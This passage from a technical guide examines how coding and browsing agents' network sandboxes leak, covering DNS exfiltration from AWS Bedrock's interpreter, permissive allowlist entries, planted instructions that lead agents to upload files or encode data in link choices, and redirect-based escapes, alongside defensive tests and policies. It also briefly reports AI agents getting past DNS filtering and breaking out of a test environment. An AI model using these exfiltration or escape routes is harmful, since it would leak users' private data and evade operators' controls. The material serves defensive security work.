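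A newer setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", makes the job fail instead. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and an administrator can turn it on for a whole installation. Projects can't switch it off in their configuration files. But the setting checks only that a command with the library's name exists. A project that supplies its own image or set-up script also controls which program runs under that name, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation there. GitLab advises operators to restrict outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host. A project's configuration can't remove restrictions set outside the job.

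GitLab says it introduced the sandbox in version 18.7 and made it generally available in 18.8. It requires custom images to use version 0.0.20 or later of Anthropic's library, which rules out the versions with the empty-list flaw.

#### The cost of stopping instead

Designers are tempted to avoid failing closed because it turns a security problem into an outage. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026), an incident report, describes a change to the default set-up that made flows depend on WebSockets, long-lived two-way connections that the sandbox's proxy did not support. New projects with the default configuration could not start flows while the sandbox was active. An operator under pressure could have restored service by removing the sandbox, and might then have forgotten to put it back.

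The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. As a compromise, Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the user and the model outside the virtual machine and kept the code that the agent runs inside. If the virtual machine crashes, the agent can still help the user find the fault. The network controls continue to apply to the code, where an operator most needs them.

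### Traffic the check does not cover

A check on web requests does not restrict DNS lookups, which the operator has to control separately. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter is a cloud service in which agents run programs. AWS had advertised its Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation", but the security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported on 16 March that programs in this mode could still make DNS queries. DNS queries and answers can both carry text, so a program in the sandbox could exchange data with an outsider.

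Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes tests in which researchers planted instructions in a data file and influenced the code an agent wrote to process it. Through the resulting channel, they listed a customer's cloud storage and extracted whole files, some with credentials and personal data. The environment still showed network access as disabled. How much an attacker could take depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. One default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all of an account's S3 storage and had full access to its stored secrets.

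AWS reviewed the research and concluded that the service was working as intended. Instead of issuing a patch, it changed the documentation to explain that Sandbox mode allows DNS resolution. Some lookups are needed because a program has to find the storage service before it can read files from it. But those lookups involve only the names of AWS's own services, and a resolver can answer those and refuse the rest. Customers also had no reason to add a DNS filter themselves, because AWS had originally promised isolation.

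AWS took further steps after the public disclosure, and data can no longer leave Sandbox mode through DNS, according to BeyondTrust's update of 22 April. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found the same weakness. Gębala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, an engineer's account of his own tests, says that AWS had already tightened the mode when Unit 42 published on 7 April. AWS's documentation now describes Sandbox mode in weaker terms, as an option for "limited external network access to AWS services".

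In March, an outside expert told Infosecurity Magazine that anyone with critical data should move from Sandbox mode to VPC mode, which places the interpreter in a private network that the customer configures. Gębala tested VPC mode on 26 April and found that it still leaked DNS queries unless the customer had added AWS's DNS firewall. A customer who only followed the expert's advice could therefore have moved from a mode that AWS had repaired to one that still had the gap. The new setup might even have passed AWS's automated compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*. The rule fails a custom interpreter in Sandbox or public mode, but it checks only the mode, so a pass does not establish that anything filters DNS.

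Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the case shows perimeter controls to be "architecturally insufficient" for agents that execute code. Closing the DNS route was later enough to stop this leak, which is evidence against so broad a conclusion. But DNS filters can also fail. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got past DNS filtering in September 2026.

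#### Other networks and earlier moments

Ordinary web traffic can escape a check too. A company with several private networks in AWS may send all their traffic through one shared firewall. AWS explains that, by default, the firewall's domain filter checks only traffic that starts in the firewall's own network. Traffic from the other networks passes through without being compared against the domain list until the operator adds their address ranges to a variable in the rules. Because every connection goes through the firewall, an operator could easily assume that the firewall checks them all.

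Some programs run before the check begins. GitLab lets a project define a set-up script that runs outside the sandbox before the agent starts work, so the sandbox's allowlist does not apply to it. According to GitLab, the script has access to tokens belonging to the person who triggered the flow. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore influence commands that run with a colleague's credentials.

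Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related problem, in which Claude Code ran code at start-up before users had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read a project's configuration only after the user accepts the prompt. GitLab operators can apply the same principle by treating set-up scripts as untrusted code and limiting network access on the machine that runs them.

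### Tests for an operator

An operator can find many of these failures by sending a few harmless requests. The requests should come from the environment where the agent runs, because a different container image or network may have different protection. Each tool that can reach the network needs its own test. To test the lookalike domain, the direct connection and the DNS lookup, the operator should use a domain and server they own, so that they can check from outside whether anything arrived.

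| Test | Result if the control works | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Request a permitted host, then one that is absent from the list | The first loads and the second does not | A sandbox that never started, as in GitLab's fallback |
| Request a lookalike that starts with a permitted name but belongs to the operator's own test domain | The software refuses | A comparison of only the start of the name |
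| Empty the list and request a host that it used to permit | The software refuses | An empty list that removes the restriction |
| Connect straight to the test server's numerical address, using a program that ignores proxy settings | The connection fails, or the firewall drops it before any content passes | A route around the proxy, or a firewall that checks only names |
| Look up a new name under the test domain | No query reaches that domain's name servers | DNS traffic outside the check |

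The request to a permitted host matters because a disconnected machine would pass every other test. If that request returns an error, the firewall may not be the cause. AWS notes that a permitted site may return a "forbidden" status because it has misidentified the agent's browser as an unwanted bot. The firewall's log can show whether the firewall was responsible, since it records each connection the firewall blocked. Changes to the firewall's rules need a few minutes to take effect, so a test run immediately after a change may test the old rules.

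The evidence for the DNS test has to come from the name servers' logs. Bedrock's interpreter returned a message that network access was disabled while data was leaving through DNS lookups, so a message inside the sandbox proves little. The test should also use a new domain name each time, because a resolver may answer a lookup for a name it has already looked up from its cache, without querying the domain's name servers.

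Two of the tests need adjusting for particular products. GitLab always permits several hosts, whatever the operator enters, so the empty-list test should use a host outside that group. With a firewall that reads the announced name, an unlisted server may record the start of a connection even when the control works, so the operator should check whether any content got through.

The operator should repeat the tests after each update to the agent, the sandbox or the container image. All five could still have passed on a version of Claude Code with the null-byte flaw, because the proxy handled ordinary names correctly. Finding such a flaw requires deliberately malformed input, which is work for the software's maker and security researchers. An operator can install updates promptly and add a network rule outside the agent's machine that does not depend on how the proxy parses the name.

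## When a permitted site can pass data on

A sound check on every route establishes which host receives a request, but not who can read it there. The case for the three controls depends on the assumption that no hostile party can. This assumption is reasonable for a documentation server that a company runs for its own staff, but much weaker for code hosts and package registries, which coding agents use constantly and which exist so that strangers can store and share files.

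### One host, many customers

A host name identifies a service, not a customer of that service. A company's private code and a repository that an attacker created this morning can both be on `github.com`. Only the path distinguishes them, so a check that compares hosts treats them alike. Model repositories, cloud storage and package registries have the same structure. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security company, explains how several popular entries could let an outsider collect data:

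| Entry | Why operators add it | How an outsider could receive data |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | To install JavaScript packages | Anyone with a free account can publish packages, so an agent could publish private data in one |
| `github.com` | To download code | An agent could upload data to a public repository |
| `docs.google.com` | To read a company's documents | The same host serves Google Forms, and an outsider can own the form that receives an answer |
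| `*.amazonaws.com` | To reach one storage area | Any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create a storage area under the same domain |

Uploading to GitHub or npm requires an account, but an agent that holds no passwords can still do it if an attacker's planted instructions include a key to the attacker's own account. PromptArmor therefore tells operators to check whether a service accepts uploads from any account holder, whether an outsider can set up an address or form there and watch what arrives, and who controls the domain. An attacker can also put further instructions on a shared host for the agent to fetch.

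Whether a list of permitted hosts prevents publishing depends partly on how each service is set up. npm accepts new packages at the same host that serves downloads. PyPI, the main registry for Python, is one of the few shared services that clearly separate reading from writing. It accepts uploads at a separate host, so an operator who lists only the download hosts, without a wildcard, has already blocked publishing to PyPI.

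### The preset list in Codex

OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for Codex's cloud agent gives up some protection so that builds work with little set-up. Its 71 domains include `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `bitbucket.org`, several container image registries, and `azure.com`, where Microsoft's cloud customers can create host names. OpenAI's description of the preset does not specify whether an entry covers subdomains. If entries do cover them, an attacker could rent a machine under `azure.com` and receive the agent's requests directly. The list also contains `rubyforge.org`, a code host that closed in 2014. If a closed service's domain lapses, whoever registers it next can receive requests from agents whose lists still include it.

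The preset still blocks a great deal. In OpenAI's planted bug report example, the script sends the commit to a host that is not on the list, so the request would fail and an attacker would have to rebuild the attack around a listed site. Because the environment's stored secrets have already been removed, the main thing left to steal is the source code. An open-source project loses nothing if its code leaks, but the code for an unreleased product may be the most valuable thing a company owns.

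Permitting only requests that fetch pages stops most uploads, including the publishing of new npm packages. It also interferes with legitimate work, because git's usual HTTPS protocol sends a POST request even to download a repository. Some leaks remain possible. According to PromptArmor, for example, a Google Forms address can contain answers to the form's questions, so a request that appears only to fetch a page can deliver them.

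OpenAI keeps Codex's internet access off until an operator turns it on, an approach that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called sensible. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs behind a firewall that by default permits a recommended list of hosts for downloading dependencies, and always permits the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub. An operator with a narrow job can improve on both presets by starting from Codex's empty list.

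### A model-hosting site approved in full

Some of an agent's permitted sites are chosen by its vendor. Claude Code's web fetcher has a built-in list of sites it can open without asking, and that list included `huggingface.co`, where companies and researchers publish AI models. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2491853 (CVE-2026-54316)* (2026), the entry was only the host name, so it covered every page on the site, including repositories that an attacker controlled. An attacker who could get the agent to read their text could lead it to request files from such a repository. Hugging Face counts those requests as downloads, and the attacker could use the counts to receive data from the agent.

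The flaw, CVE-2026-54316, affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 to 2.1.162, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. The earlier versions that fixed the faulty name comparison and the null-byte flaw still had this one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June and adds that the built-in approval skipped the permission prompt and ignored `--allowedTools`, an option operators use to control the agent's use of tools. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the flaw's official record in the CVE catalogue, classes it as a permissive list of allowed inputs.

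Every request in such a leak would have been an ordinary file read, so a rule that limits the agent to GET requests would have permitted it. A filter that scans requests for secrets would probably have found none, because the information lay in which files the agent requested and how often.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* gives the flaw a preliminary severity score of 5.3 out of 10 and lists NVD's score as 9.1, both under the same version of the scoring system. Red Hat assumes that the attack is complex and needs some action by the user. NVD assumes neither, and it also counts a high risk that the attacker could alter data, which is hard to justify because the advisory describes only disclosure. Without that risk, NVD's score would be 7.5.

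Updating Claude Code does not update copies that other companies distribute. Red Hat shipped version 2.1.138 in OpenShift Dev Spaces, its product for cloud development environments. Its tracking entry for the flaw, last changed on 7 July, still had the status "new". Red Hat listed no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability. An operator could have avoided depending on Anthropic's list by keeping a second one in a proxy or firewall outside the agent, which would include `huggingface.co` only if the operator had added it.

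### Services with their own internet connection

A permitted service can also make requests of its own. Many companies run a package proxy, which downloads packages from public registries when developers ask for them and keeps copies. An agent that can contact only this proxy has no direct route to the internet, but it can reach whatever it can make the proxy contact, through either the proxy's normal features or a flaw. This is the same structure as SSRF, with the permitted service as the trusted machine. The operator's check for private addresses does not help, because it examines the proxy's address and not the addresses the proxy contacts.

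The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left their test environment through such a permitted service. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, published by GitLab, Abeles argues that confinement depends on the services the agent can reach as well as on the sandbox itself. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) compares agents with conventional build systems, which also use package proxies but follow a fixed sequence of steps. An agent can try a different approach after a refusal, so a weakness that no build script would have touched can matter once an agent uses the same service.

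A permitted site can pass data on even when it works as designed. Some services fetch any address a customer supplies to preview a link, import a file or archive a page. Build services run code from a repository, often with full internet access, so an agent that can change the repository may get its code to run outside the sandbox. InfoQ reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this kind of weakness a "trust handoff". The agent stays within its limits, but a component with greater privileges acts on something the agent produced.

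Operators can reduce the risk by giving the permitted service an allowlist too. A package proxy, for example, needs to contact only a few registries. InfoQ also recommends that sensitive internal services authenticate each request instead of accepting every request from a development network.

### Rules narrower than a host

A path rule permits only part of a site. GitHub's firewall for Copilot, for example, accepts full URLs as well as domains. In the Hugging Face case, an entry limited to the site's documentation would have excluded strangers' repositories. Path rules work best on sites that give each customer a fixed part of the path, as GitHub does by putting the account name first. They work poorly for package registries, because one project can depend on hundreds of packages, each from a different publisher.

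Only the tool or a decrypting proxy can apply a path rule. Either one has to convert the path to a standard form before comparing it, because a path can contain segments that lead back out of a permitted folder. Even a correct path rule doesn't control who can read the permitted part. For example, anyone can read the comments an agent posts in its company's public repository.

An account rule permits requests only on behalf of a particular customer. Anthropic adopted one after a researcher's report about Claude Cowork. Cowork's allowlist had to include `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs Anthropic's models, but the same host also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits PromptArmor with finding that planted instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account, using a key the attacker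 supplied. The proxy allowed the upload because the host was on the allowlist.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function the host offers. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes a request only if it carries the session's own token. It also blocks headers that would make those servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

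Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had already recommended such a restriction for Claude's code interpreter, a separate product with the same host on its list. His post *Claude Pirate* points out that the host was available under the default setting, "Package managers only", which users could easily assume was safe. Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report as out of scope an hour later. By 30 October it had told him that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a process mistake. Willison's post about Cowork appeared on 14 January 2026, less than three months after Rehberger's report. If Anthropic had by then restricted accounts wherever that host was on a list, Cowork would have been protected too.

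Account rules take work to extend, because each service identifies its customers differently. An operator needs separate software for GitHub, Amazon's storage and each other service. Account rules don't cover requests that need no account, such as the downloads that Hugging Face counts. The permitted account also needs limits, because an agent with its company's GitHub key might be able to make a private repository public. InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the repository or task being worked on.

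A mirror replaces a public registry with a private copy that holds only approved packages. If an agent requests a package that isn't in the copy, a strict mirror returns an error and forwards nothing. A package proxy that downloads on demand would forward the request to the public registry, along with any text the agent put in the package's name. If a separate machine brings in new packages, the mirror needs no internet connection, so a flaw in the mirror would not by itself let the agent send data out.

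Somebody has to maintain a mirror by approving every package and update, including urgent security fixes, and a build stops when something is missing from it. A team with a settled set of dependencies can manage this, but a mirror would block much of the work of an agent whose job is to try out new libraries.

### Addresses already in the conversation

An exact-address rule permits specific full web addresses instead of every page on a host. It suits agents that read the open web, because an operator cannot list every site they might need. The rule relies on the idea that an address cannot contain private data if whoever wrote it had no access to that data.

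The web fetch tool that Anthropic runs on its own servers follows a rule of this kind, which stops Claude from composing addresses. The late-2025 version accepts addresses from users, from earlier results, and from the output of tools that the programmer's own software runs. It refuses addresses from the server tools in which Claude runs code, because a program could add private data to an address and print the result. This exclusion became more important with a 2026 version that lets Claude write and run code to filter the pages it fetches.

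If planted text leads Claude to add a user's phone number to a link, the tool refuses the new address because it has not appeared before. In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) reports finding the same restriction when he tested the tool in Anthropic's consumer app.

The drawback is that Claude cannot use what it knows about how a site is organised. A person who has read the manual for version 3 of a program can often find the version 4 manual by changing one digit in the address, but Claude has to search for the page or ask the user for a link.

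Willison objected mainly to the phrase "user messages". In a program built on Claude, the user's message is whatever text the program sends under that label, and an email assistant might paste a stranger's whole email into it. Every link in the email would then count as supplied by the user. The output of the programmer's own tools can contain strangers' text too. But an attacker's link cannot contain data the attacker does not have, and Willison considered the ban on composed addresses the most protective part of the design. He thought a list of permitted domains would be much stronger, provided that none of the domains could leak data, which he called "a tricky proposition".

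In July 2026, researcher Ayush Paul disclosed a gap in the rule. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the tool could also open links from pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could therefore supply both the instructions and the links, and learn about the user from which links Claude opened. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Chat sessions can include such details because Claude keeps memories of earlier conversations.

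The tool had behaved as Anthropic's 2025 documentation described. It was wrong to assume that following an existing link reveals nothing about the user. Willison had made the same assumption when he wrote in 2025 that nobody could use the consumer app's tool to extract data.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and paid him no bounty. It closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account but describes the attack as prevented only "for now". Neither report gives the date Anthropic first knew of the problem, so outsiders cannot judge how long it left the gap open.

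The fix makes the tool less useful. An agent that opens a manual's contents page can no longer follow a link from there to a chapter, unless a search also returns the chapter or the user supplies its address. Claude can also still choose among an attacker's links, because the attacker can place several in an email or get several pages into the search results. But a hostile site can no longer keep offering new links in response to Claude's earlier choices, so the attacker can learn far less from which links Claude opens.

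### Addresses in an independent index

OpenAI takes its permitted addresses from a crawler, a program that finds public web pages and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it hasn't, the software either directs ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user that the address may include information from the conversation.

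OpenAI claims only that this prevents the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address itself when it fetches something, not that the page will be truthful or free of hostile instructions. Even that protection is not certain, since OpenAI says an address that is already public is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. If the invented weather site had a public page for each city, the address for Leeds would be in the index, and requesting it would still disclose the user's interest in Leeds. The note about the oncology appointment would not get through automatically, because nobody would have published an address that contained it.

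OpenAI prefers the index to a list of trusted sites partly because trusted sites can redirect an agent elsewhere, and partly because strict lists cause frequent warnings, which lead to approval fatigue. The index has a milder form of the warning problem. A public crawler does not record private documents, pages published a minute ago or links made for one person, so an agent that works with such material will often trigger the warning. The user must then judge whether any part of a long address encodes something private. Few operators could copy the design because it requires a crawler that covers much of the public web.

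OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* gives the technical details. Rehberger, who reviewed it for Embrace The Red, calls the design a significant improvement but does not consider the problem solved. His main objection, which he says also appears in the paper, is that an attacker can assign meanings to pages already in the index. The agent's choice of pages then conveys information, even though each address is public and harmless by itself. The amount of information grows with the number of pages and requests. Rehberger thinks a larger blog probably already has enough indexed pages for this.

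Rehberger suggests that an agent should not open the same address twice in a session, or should reuse a stored copy for a few minutes. Either measure would make it harder to send a long message with a small set of pages, though limited leaks would still be possible. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does this. Anthropic's web fetch tool stores results to improve speed, but Anthropic warns that this behaviour may change, so operators should not rely on it for protection.

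Rehberger also doubts that every OpenAI developer will know about the check and use it. An attacker needs only one feature that loads addresses without it. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps did not have it. OpenAI added further protection around August 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the check also covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, its web browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

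Both companies' rules keep composed text out of the address, but both let an attacker add to the set of permitted addresses. An attacker can do this with Claude's tool by getting links into the conversation or the search results, and with OpenAI's by publishing pages and waiting for the crawler to find them. The second method takes longer and leaves public evidence, but the attacker can prepare thousands of pages in advance. For users who want a tighter limit, OpenAI has introduced Lockdown Mode, which restricts outbound requests that could carry sensitive data. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI is making it available to eligible personal accounts, including free ones.

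Exact-address rules work only for tools that fetch pages. They would block a package installer, which builds addresses from names and version numbers, and they would not check the code that git uploads in the body of a request. An operator whose agent has a command line therefore needs a mirror or an account rule for those programs, even if the agent's web fetcher opens only exact addresses.

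## Refusing redirects

The case for the three controls also depends on a request ending at the destination the check approved. A host check alone can't guarantee this, because the server at a permitted host can reply with a redirect to another address. The request goes further only if the client, the software that sends web requests for the agent, follows the redirect, and many clients do so unless a programmer has turned that off.

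### The reply and its status codes

Every HTTP reply starts with a three-digit status code. Codes from 300 to 399 tell the client that it has more to do, and a header called Location usually gives the new address:

```
HTTP/1.1 307 Temporary Redirect
Location: https://files.example.net/inbox
```

A client can refuse every redirect and still comply with the HTTP standard, RFC 9110. Its section *3xx Redirection* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) permits a client to follow the Location header automatically but does not require it. The section also calls for care when redirecting requests that change something, since the user might not want to repeat them elsewhere.

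A client that follows a redirect works out the new address, updates some headers, changes the method if the status code calls for it, and sends the request again. The five common redirect codes differ mainly in how the client should handle a POST request, which usually has a body.

| Code | Usual purpose | What happens to a POST | Does the body go to the new address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 Moved Permanently | A page has a new permanent address | The client may change it to GET, and most do | Usually not |
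| 302 Found | A page is temporarily elsewhere | The client may change it to GET, and most do | Usually not |
| 303 See Other | The result of a submitted form is on another page | The client fetches the new page with GET | No |
| 307 Temporary Redirect | A page is temporarily elsewhere | The client must keep the method | Yes |
| 308 Permanent Redirect | A page has a new permanent address | The client must keep the method | Yes |

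Redirect codes 307 and 308 are the most dangerous for an agent that uploads data. If the agent posts a file to a permitted host and the host replies with either code, a client that follows the redirect uploads the whole file again to the new address. For *307 Temporary Redirect*, a developer tested this in Firefox, Chrome and the command-line program curl, and all three repeated an identical POST.

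The standard's published entry on 308 omitted the rule about methods. *RFC Errata* (2022), the RFC Editor's official list of corrections, added it in November 2022. A programmer working from the uncorrected entry could have assumed that 308 drops the body, as 301 usually does.

Codes 301 and 302 are not reliably safe either. Some early clients repeated a POST after these redirects and others did not, and the standard still allows both. A redirected GET can also disclose data through its headers or the new address.

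### From a permitted page to a stranger's server

Suppose an operator lets an agent send crash logs to `support.example.com`, which belongs to a software supplier. To count clicks on outgoing links, the supplier also runs an open redirect on that host, which is a page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link. In a comment on a bug report, an attacker claims that the supplier now collects logs through a new link. The link leads to the open redirect and names the attacker's server, `files.example.net`, as the destination.

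1. The agent believes the comment and asks its tool to post the log to the link.
2. The software extracts the host, finds it on the list, gets a public address from DNS and verifies the supplier's certificate. The check succeeds at every step.
3. The client posts the log. The forwarding page ignores it and replies with a 307 that gives the attacker's address.
4. The client posts the log again, this time to `files.example.net`.

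The attacker did not need to break into the supplier's server, and the operator's record of approved addresses shows only the supplier's host. If the forwarding page had replied with a 302, most clients would have followed it without sending the log. But the link determines the new address, so an agent that had followed an instruction to add a password to the link would still have sent the password to the attacker in an ordinary GET request.

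This is the problem that OpenAI sees in a list of trusted sites when the safety check looks only at the first domain.

ChatGPT had a weakness of this kind, which the security company Tenable disclosed along with several others in *HackedGPT* on 5 November 2025. Before ChatGPT displayed a link or an image, it checked with OpenAI's servers that the address was safe. Tenable found that this check always approved `bing.com` addresses. Bing wraps its search results in links that start on `bing.com` and redirect to the site in question, which Tenable called "an open redirect as a service". Tenable's researchers used these links to get ChatGPT to display images that the check should have blocked. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could also have used the links to lead people to a phishing site.

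Bing's use of redirects was ordinary, since many search engines and newsletters count clicks this way. The mistake was to assume that a link starting on Bing's host would also end there. OpenAI's newer check looks up each address in an index instead of approving a whole site, but an indexed address can also redirect, so the check must cover the address it redirects to as well.

A redirect can also point to an internal address. If the forwarding page had named `10.0.5.20`, a client inside the operator's network would have sent the request to an internal machine that the attacker could not reach directly. This is SSRF through a permitted site. *Outbound policy (SSRF guard)*, part of the documentation for Warlock.js, a JavaScript framework with tools for building agents, warns that an address can pass every check and still redirect to the cloud metadata service. Requiring https at every step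 prevents much of this, as it does with DNS rebinding. Some metadata services also require a special header, which a redirect cannot add.

### Four policies for the same redirect

A client can refuse all redirects, follow only those that stay on the same host, recheck every new address, or return the new address to the agent. The table shows how each policy handles a redirect from `support.example.com` when the operator's list also contains `downloads.example.com`.

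| New address | Refuse all | Follow within the host | Recheck every hop | Return to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another page on `support.example.com` | Stops | Follows | Follows | Stops until the agent asks again |
| `downloads.example.com` | Stops | Stops | Follows | Stops until the agent asks again |
| `files.example.net`, absent from the list | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops, and a new request needs permission |
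| `10.0.5.20`, a private address | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops, and a new request needs permission |

#### Refuse all redirects

When the client refuses redirects, the crash log reaches the supplier and goes no further. The client doesn't have to check the new address, so programmers don't have to write a second comparison that they could get wrong. The rule should cover every reply in the 300 range that has a Location header, not just those with familiar codes, because Fielding and colleagues allow clients to follow the header even if they don't recognise the code.

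Refusing redirects breaks old links, shortened links, most sign-in pages, and sites that move visitors from http to https. It also breaks some downloads, such as project release files on GitHub, which redirects those requests to a separate host. An agent that reads the open web would fail too often under this policy. The policy suits a tool that sends one kind of request to one service, because the operator can look up the final address once and store it. Somebody must then update the stored address when the service moves.

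#### Follow only within the host

A client with this policy also prevents the attacker from getting the log, and it can follow redirects to pages that have moved within a site. It fails when a site redirects visitors from `example.com` to `www.example.com`, because those are different hosts.

Following redirects within the same host assumes that everything on that host is equally trustworthy. That may be true of the supplier's site, but on a code-hosting site a redirect can lead from one customer's pages to another's. If the operator has permitted only part of a site, the client has to apply the path rule to the new address too. It should also compare the scheme and port, because a redirect from https to http would expose the request to eavesdroppers, and another port may belong to a different service. The client also has to repeat its test for private addresses, because DNS rebinding can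 make the same hostname resolve to a private address on the second request.

#### Recheck every hop

Each redirect in a chain is one hop. To recheck each hop, a client turns off automatic redirect following, reads the Location header itself, and runs the full check on the new address before sending anything to it. A redirect to `files.example.net` fails because that host is not on the list of allowed destinations. Warlock.js works this way and follows at most five redirects by default, the limit recommended by an early version of the HTTP standard. The limit keeps a client from following a redirect loop indefinitely.

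This policy is the least disruptive for an operator who already has a good list of permitted hosts. It breaks downloads whose final redirect leads to a host missing from the list, and the operator may need several attempts to find all the missing hosts.

According to Warlock.js, a redirect can only take its client to an address that the original request could have reached directly. This limit is only as strict as the rules for direct requests. If the operator sets no allowlist, Warlock.js permits every public host, so a redirect to `files.example.net` would pass. Docker's fetcher also rechecks each redirect against the operator's list, but without a list it only tests for private addresses.

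The guarantee also covers only the destination, not the data sent there. Suppose the operator permits `support.example.com` for crash logs and `github.com` for downloading code. A 307 redirect from the first to the second would pass the recheck, and GitHub would receive a log meant for the supplier. A client can prevent this by refusing any 307 or 308 that leads to another host. Docker's fetcher avoids the problem because it sends only GET requests without bodies.

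#### Return the new address to the agent

Claude Code's web fetcher does not automatically follow redirects to a different host. According to Anthropic, the tool returns a short text with the original and new addresses, and Claude has to make a second call to fetch the page. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, observed the same behaviour and found that the tool follows redirects within a host automatically.

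The second call goes through the same checks as any other, including Anthropic's own check of the domain. In the example, the user would see a prompt that names `files.example.net`, which is more informative than a prompt about the supplier's forwarding page. Legitimate redirects still work but take an extra step.

The policy assumes that something other than the misled model decides whether to follow the redirect. In Claude Code, this depends on the permission mode. The manual mode and the mode that automatically accepts file edits ask the user about a new domain unless an existing rule or Anthropic's built-in list of documentation sites covers it. The automatic mode and the mode that bypasses permissions skip the prompt, except for domains the user has marked for one. A rule that permits every domain also removes the prompt. Without a prompt or a blocking rule, an agent that believed the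 attacker's comment may well follow the redirect too.

A refusal in one tool can also lead the agent to try another. Claude Code's fetcher refuses requests to `localhost`, the usual name for the agent's own machine, and returns an error message with instructions to use curl through the shell instead. This helps developers test local websites, but the protection then depends on the rules for shell commands.

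The server that sends a redirect also writes the new address, and that server may be hostile. It could use a series of redirects the way Ayush Paul used the links in fetched pages, offering a new address after each choice the agent makes. A tool that opens only addresses already in the conversation should therefore not add redirect addresses to the ones it can open.

### Removing credentials between hosts

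Many requests include a header with a password or access token. If a client copies that header to a redirected request, the new host receives the credential and may be able to use it. This can happen even when the operator's software adds the token after the model writes the tool call, so that the agent never has access to it.

Fielding and colleagues tell clients that follow a redirect to remove or replace certain headers that the client software generated, including Authorization, which usually holds a token, and Cookie, which can keep a user signed in. Where there are security implications, they ask clients only to consider removing headers that a programmer added. A programmer can put a token in a header with any name, so a client that complies may still send a token to the new destination.

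Docker's fetcher removes every header that the operator supplied whenever a redirect changes the host. The standard programming library it uses removes only three named headers when a redirect leads to another domain. Docker's own example has an Authorization header and a custom one called `X-Internal-Client`, and the library alone would have sent the custom header to the new host. Warlock.js removes three named headers, so a token in a custom header could remain, but it removes them when the scheme or port changes as well as when the host does.

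Removing headers doesn't protect the body, so the attacker in the example would still receive the crash log. Docker's fetcher also attaches the operator's headers to every direct request, so if the list contains five hosts, all five can receive the token without any redirect. Docker therefore advises operators who use credentials to permit only the hosts that should receive them. An operator with two services that need different tokens should set up two tools.

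Returning the new address to the agent can also expose a token. The agent's second call is a new request rather than a redirect, so a tool that attaches a token to every request would send it to the new address. The operator can prevent this by tying each token to a particular host.

### How the protection gets lost

JavaScript's built-in fetch function, Python's widely used requests library and Go's standard web client all follow redirects by default, while curl follows them only if the command includes an option to do so. If a programmer checks the host carefully and then passes the approved address to one of the first three, a redirect can still lead to an unapproved host. The code looks correct because the check runs before the request, but it runs only once, and the library may then contact several more hosts without repeating it.

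A tool may also make requests that its programmer forgets about. Before it fetches a page, for example, it may request robots.txt, the file that specifies which parts of a site automated visitors may read. Docker's fetcher applies its domain list to that request too. If a tool handles redirects safely for pages but downloads robots.txt or images with the library's default settings, a hostile server can redirect those requests instead.

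Replacing a component can also remove the protection. Warlock.js lets programmers substitute their own function for sending requests, for testing or to use a proxy. The recheck works only if that function applies the instruction not to follow redirects automatically.

An operator can test for these mistakes with two servers they own, only the first of which is on the list of permitted destinations. The first server should answer a harmless POST with a 302 redirect to the second, and in a separate test with a 307. If the second server's log shows any request, the control has failed. The operator should repeat the test with a redirect to a test service on a private address, and run every test separately for each tool and for the command line.

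### Why an egress proxy catches many redirects

When a client follows a redirect to a new host, it normally opens a new connection. If all outbound traffic must go through an egress proxy, the proxy checks that connection like any other and doesn't need to detect the redirect. In the example, the proxy would approve the connection to `support.example.com` and then refuse the one to `files.example.net`, so the log would never reach the attacker.

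This makes a proxy a good second defence, particularly for installers and other programs whose redirect settings an operator can't easily change. It does not cover every case:

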